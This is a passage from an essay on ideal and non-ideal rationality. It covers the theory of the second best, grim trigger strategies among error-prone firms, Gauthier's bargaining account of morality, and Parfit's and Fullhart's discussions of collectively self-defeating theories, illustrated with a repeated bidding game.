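According to *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, the statisticians and decision theorists Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey held that a player should maximise expected utility based on their own estimate of what the others will do. Whether the others are rational is then a question of fact. In *The Confusion of Is and Ought in Game Theoretic Contexts*, they argued that confusing theories of how people play with theories of how they should play greatly impedes useful advice. The game theorist John Harsanyi replied, in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, that their approach throws away information when players are rational and expect one another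 to be. He added that even when they are not, the theory of ideal play can help a player form reasonable expectations.

Harsanyi's point is fair, but a player's expectations still have to match the people they are playing against. Suppose two firms know that they will bid for exactly ten contracts. By backward induction, each should bid low from the start. But suppose firm A's rival is an ordinary player who will bid high through round seven unless A undercuts it. If A bids low throughout, it earns 5 on the first contract and 1 on each of the other nine, a total of 14. If A bids high for six rounds and undercuts in the seventh, it earns 18 + 5 + 3 = 26. By copying the ideal player's strategy against someone who is not ideal, A loses almost half of what it could have earned.

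Skyrms raises a different difficulty with recommending an equilibrium to a whole society. In one theory of long but finite games, cooperation depends on each player suspecting that the other may be irrationally stubborn. Selecting that equilibrium means selecting what people believe about one another, which Skyrms compares to choosing an ideology or a propaganda campaign.

### When one improvement makes things worse

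People who cannot meet all of a model's conditions do not always do best by meeting as many as they can. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in 1956 with their theory of the second best, which concerns the conditions that a perfectly efficient economy would satisfy. If something prevents one condition from holding, satisfying the others is in general no longer the best policy.

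Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, gives an example with three goods that matter equally to consumers. Ideally, none of them would be taxed. But if one good, Y, carries a 10% tax that nobody can remove, abolishing a tax of up to 9.6% on another, Z, makes people worse off. The tax on Y pushes consumers towards the other goods, and a tax on Z partly corrects this. The best tax on Z is then about 4.6% rather than zero.

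Grim trigger does no harm among ideal agents because nobody ever sets it off, but it can do harm among people who make mistakes. Suppose that each of two firms bids low by mistake in 2% of the rounds in which it means to bid high. The chance that neither slips in a given round is 0.98², or about 96%, and the chance that cooperation survives 20 rounds is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%.

With δ at 0.95, the firms can expect 20 rounds. The table compares grim trigger with the two-round price war, which still deters deliberate undercutting here. It also covers the case where the firms rely on a shared record that misses half of the low-bid rounds.

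| Mistakes | Record of low bids | Rule | Value to each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Complete | Grim trigger | 60 |
| 2% | Complete | Grim trigger | 42.6 |
| 2% | Misses half | Grim trigger | 48.8 |
| 2% | Complete | Two-round price war | 56.9 |

With grim trigger in place, completing the record lowers each firm's payoff from 48.8 to 42.6. Better records are one of the improvements implied by the model, but here they only ensure that every accidental defection ends cooperation permanently. Firms could agree to overlook some of what a complete record shows, so the loss comes from combining better records with a punishment that suits players who never make mistakes.

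The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1977 that policy makers who cannot tell whether a partial improvement will help should follow the ideal rule wherever they can, because a mistaken departure from it would do more harm than a lucky one would do good. Lipsey replies that Ng starts from a world that was ideal until something went wrong in one place. Real policy makers start with many faults at once, and Lipsey argues that Ng's reasoning then favours leaving things as they are. Lipsey does not endorse that rule either, and thinks each change needs knowledge of the particular case. For a group with a working custom, this means finding out what the custom does before replacing it with a theoretically better one.

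Philosophers have asked whether the argument also undermines ideals of justice and rationality. Wiens (2019) stresses that the second best may be quite unlike both the ideal and its nearest feasible approximation. A reply, *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, suggests that this depends on how one measures distance from the ideal. If one counts only features that are valuable in themselves, and more of each is always better, the best achievable state may also be the closest to the ideal.

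In the bidding game, two-round price wars resemble the ideal rule less than grim trigger does, but they bring the firms much closer to the ideal payoff of 60. The ideal can therefore serve as a standard for judging outcomes even when it is a poor guide to methods. *Assessing Ideal Theories* similarly concludes that the theory of the second best does not rule out ideals as targets for reform.

### Should people become more like ideal agents?

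Another possibility is to change the people instead of the advice. Panchekha argues in *Rational Rationality* that each person gains by becoming more rational, whatever everyone else is like. In a world of one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, a newly rational person either starts exploiting cooperators or stops being exploited by defectors. But if everyone makes this change, everyone ends up worse off.

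This can happen in a game that two firms know will last ten rounds. If both follow grim trigger to the end, each earns 30. If one works out that it can safely undercut in round ten, it earns 32. The other then learns to do the same, and both earn 28. Undercutting in round nine as well again earns the first firm to do it 2 more, but leaves both 2 worse off once the other follows. After ten such steps, both firms reason perfectly and each earns 10.

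A person can also lose by becoming only partly like an ideal agent. The owner of Frank's briefcase has a known temper that deters thieves. If he learns to weigh the costs of a lawsuit calmly but cannot bind himself to sue, he loses his credible threat and becomes an easier target. An ideal agent would be calm and also able to commit to suing. *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* finds the same structure in reasoning about evidence, where approximating the ideal way of forming beliefs can be worse than not approximating it.

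Fullhart (2023), in *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, discusses plans that are excellent for someone who will complete them and bad for anyone else. Professor Procrastinate, for example, is the best person to comment on a student's paper before a job talk. Ideally, he would accept and write the comments, but he knows that if he accepts, he will not finish in time and the talk will go terribly. If he declines, a colleague will give the student mediocre help on time. He should decline, because if he accepted he would carry out only the first half of the ideal plan.

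In another of Fullhart's cases, parents promise their child a car for completing 1,000 chores over the summer, and nothing for 999. A child who is 99.9% reliable on each chore has about a 37% chance of finishing them all, and one who is 99.5% reliable has less than a 1% chance. A very disciplined person may therefore be right to refuse a plan that a perfectly disciplined one should accept. Self-improvement can still be worthwhile, but people should judge a change by what they will do after making it.

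### Reasons from a bargain that nobody made

Gauthier hoped to derive morality, not just advice, from ideal agents. In his theory, moral rules are roughly those that rational, self-interested people would accept in a fair bargain, and being disposed to keep them benefits people because others will then cooperate with them. If his argument is right, even someone who cares about nobody else has a reason to be moral.

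One difficulty is that Gauthier's bargain never took place. A person who has made a promise, or has acquired a disposition that others rely on, may have a reason to act accordingly, but it is much harder to see why a hypothetical agreement should bind anyone. I might have sold my house for ten million pounds if somebody had offered, but that is no reason for me to hand it over now. Gauthier must explain why his imaginary bargain binds people when this one does not. He answers that keeping to its terms brings society as close as possible to a voluntary association. That may appeal to people with liberal ideals, but Gauthier was trying to persuade people without any ideals.

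The result also depends on where the bargaining starts. Gauthier rules out threats and requires that no party has improved its own position by worsening another's. These restrictions make the bargain fairer, but it is not clear that selfish agents would accept them. A strong party could commit to rejecting them, just as a weak party could commit to insisting on them.

A more serious objection concerns people who have little to offer. Suppose two farmers would each gain 2 by helping each other at harvest, but the stronger could gain 3 by driving the weaker off the land and would never suffer for it. Mutual advantage gives the stronger farmer no reason not to do so. The bargain would also exclude anyone with nothing at all to offer, including animals, people too ill to work and future generations, who cannot repay anything done for them now.

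Even where Gauthier's theory reaches the usual verdict, it seems to do so for the wrong reason. If I rob a stranger, he would say I made a mistake because a disposition to rob people damages my own prospects, while most people would point to what I did to the stranger. His defenders can reply that the usual explanation moves only those who already care about strangers, and that he wanted to give everyone else a reason. His theory does give people who don't care about strangers some reason to cooperate with useful equals, but it offers little to those who most need moral protection.

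### When everyone follows a theory and everyone loses

Gauthier thought that a conception of rationality should not condemn people to do badly. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit examined a related idea. He called a theory directly collectively self-defeating if, in some cases, everyone who successfully follows it is certain to achieve their aims less well than if nobody had. "Do whatever is best for yourself" is such a theory. In a single round of the bidding game, two firms that follow it earn 1 each instead of 3.

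Parfit thought that failing as a collective code would be a fatal defect in a moral theory, because most people regard morality as a collective code that answers the question "How should we all act?" A theory of self-interest is about how each person should act, so the same failure does not refute it.

Fullhart argues that self-defeat alone is no objection to any general theory of what people ought to do. Such a theory can consistently imply that each firm should bid low and that it would be better if both bid high, because the two judgements compare different options. Firm A can choose only its own bid and must take B's as given, whereas comparing both bidding high with both bidding low treats the two bids as a single choice, which neither firm can make.

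Fullhart says that people should always act on the judgement that takes account of what others will do. He imagines a dictatorship in which the electronic shackles on 100,000 people suddenly stop working. If they all take their shackles off at once, they can overthrow the regime. If even one person does not, the regime will torture and execute everyone who did. Even if each person is 99.99% likely to act, the chance that everyone will is only about 1 in 22,000, so nobody should take their shackles off, although the best thing for all of them would be to act together.

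This reasoning could become an excuse for never doing one's part. Fullhart replies that the best group plan still matters when we assign blame. Professor Procrastinate is right to decline the request, given that he will not write the comments, but the student may blame him for not writing them because he easily could, whereas the frightened citizens deserve no such blame. When people meet repeatedly, each can often do better by starting to cooperate, so the conflict between the two judgements may disappear.

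The argument is convincing about a person who cannot affect what others do. But advice that everyone hears at the same time can affect what others do, because it changes what people expect of one another. This makes no difference in a single round of the bidding game, where bidding low is better whatever the other firm does, but it can decide the outcome of the repeated game. At a δ of 0.9, if an adviser publicly recommends grim trigger and each firm thinks the other is at least 6% likely to listen, both do best to follow the advice. The hundred prisoners at 99 degrees are in a similar position. If someone called on them all to turn their dials down, each would have reason to do so as long as they thought there was more than about a one in four chance that at least one other would.
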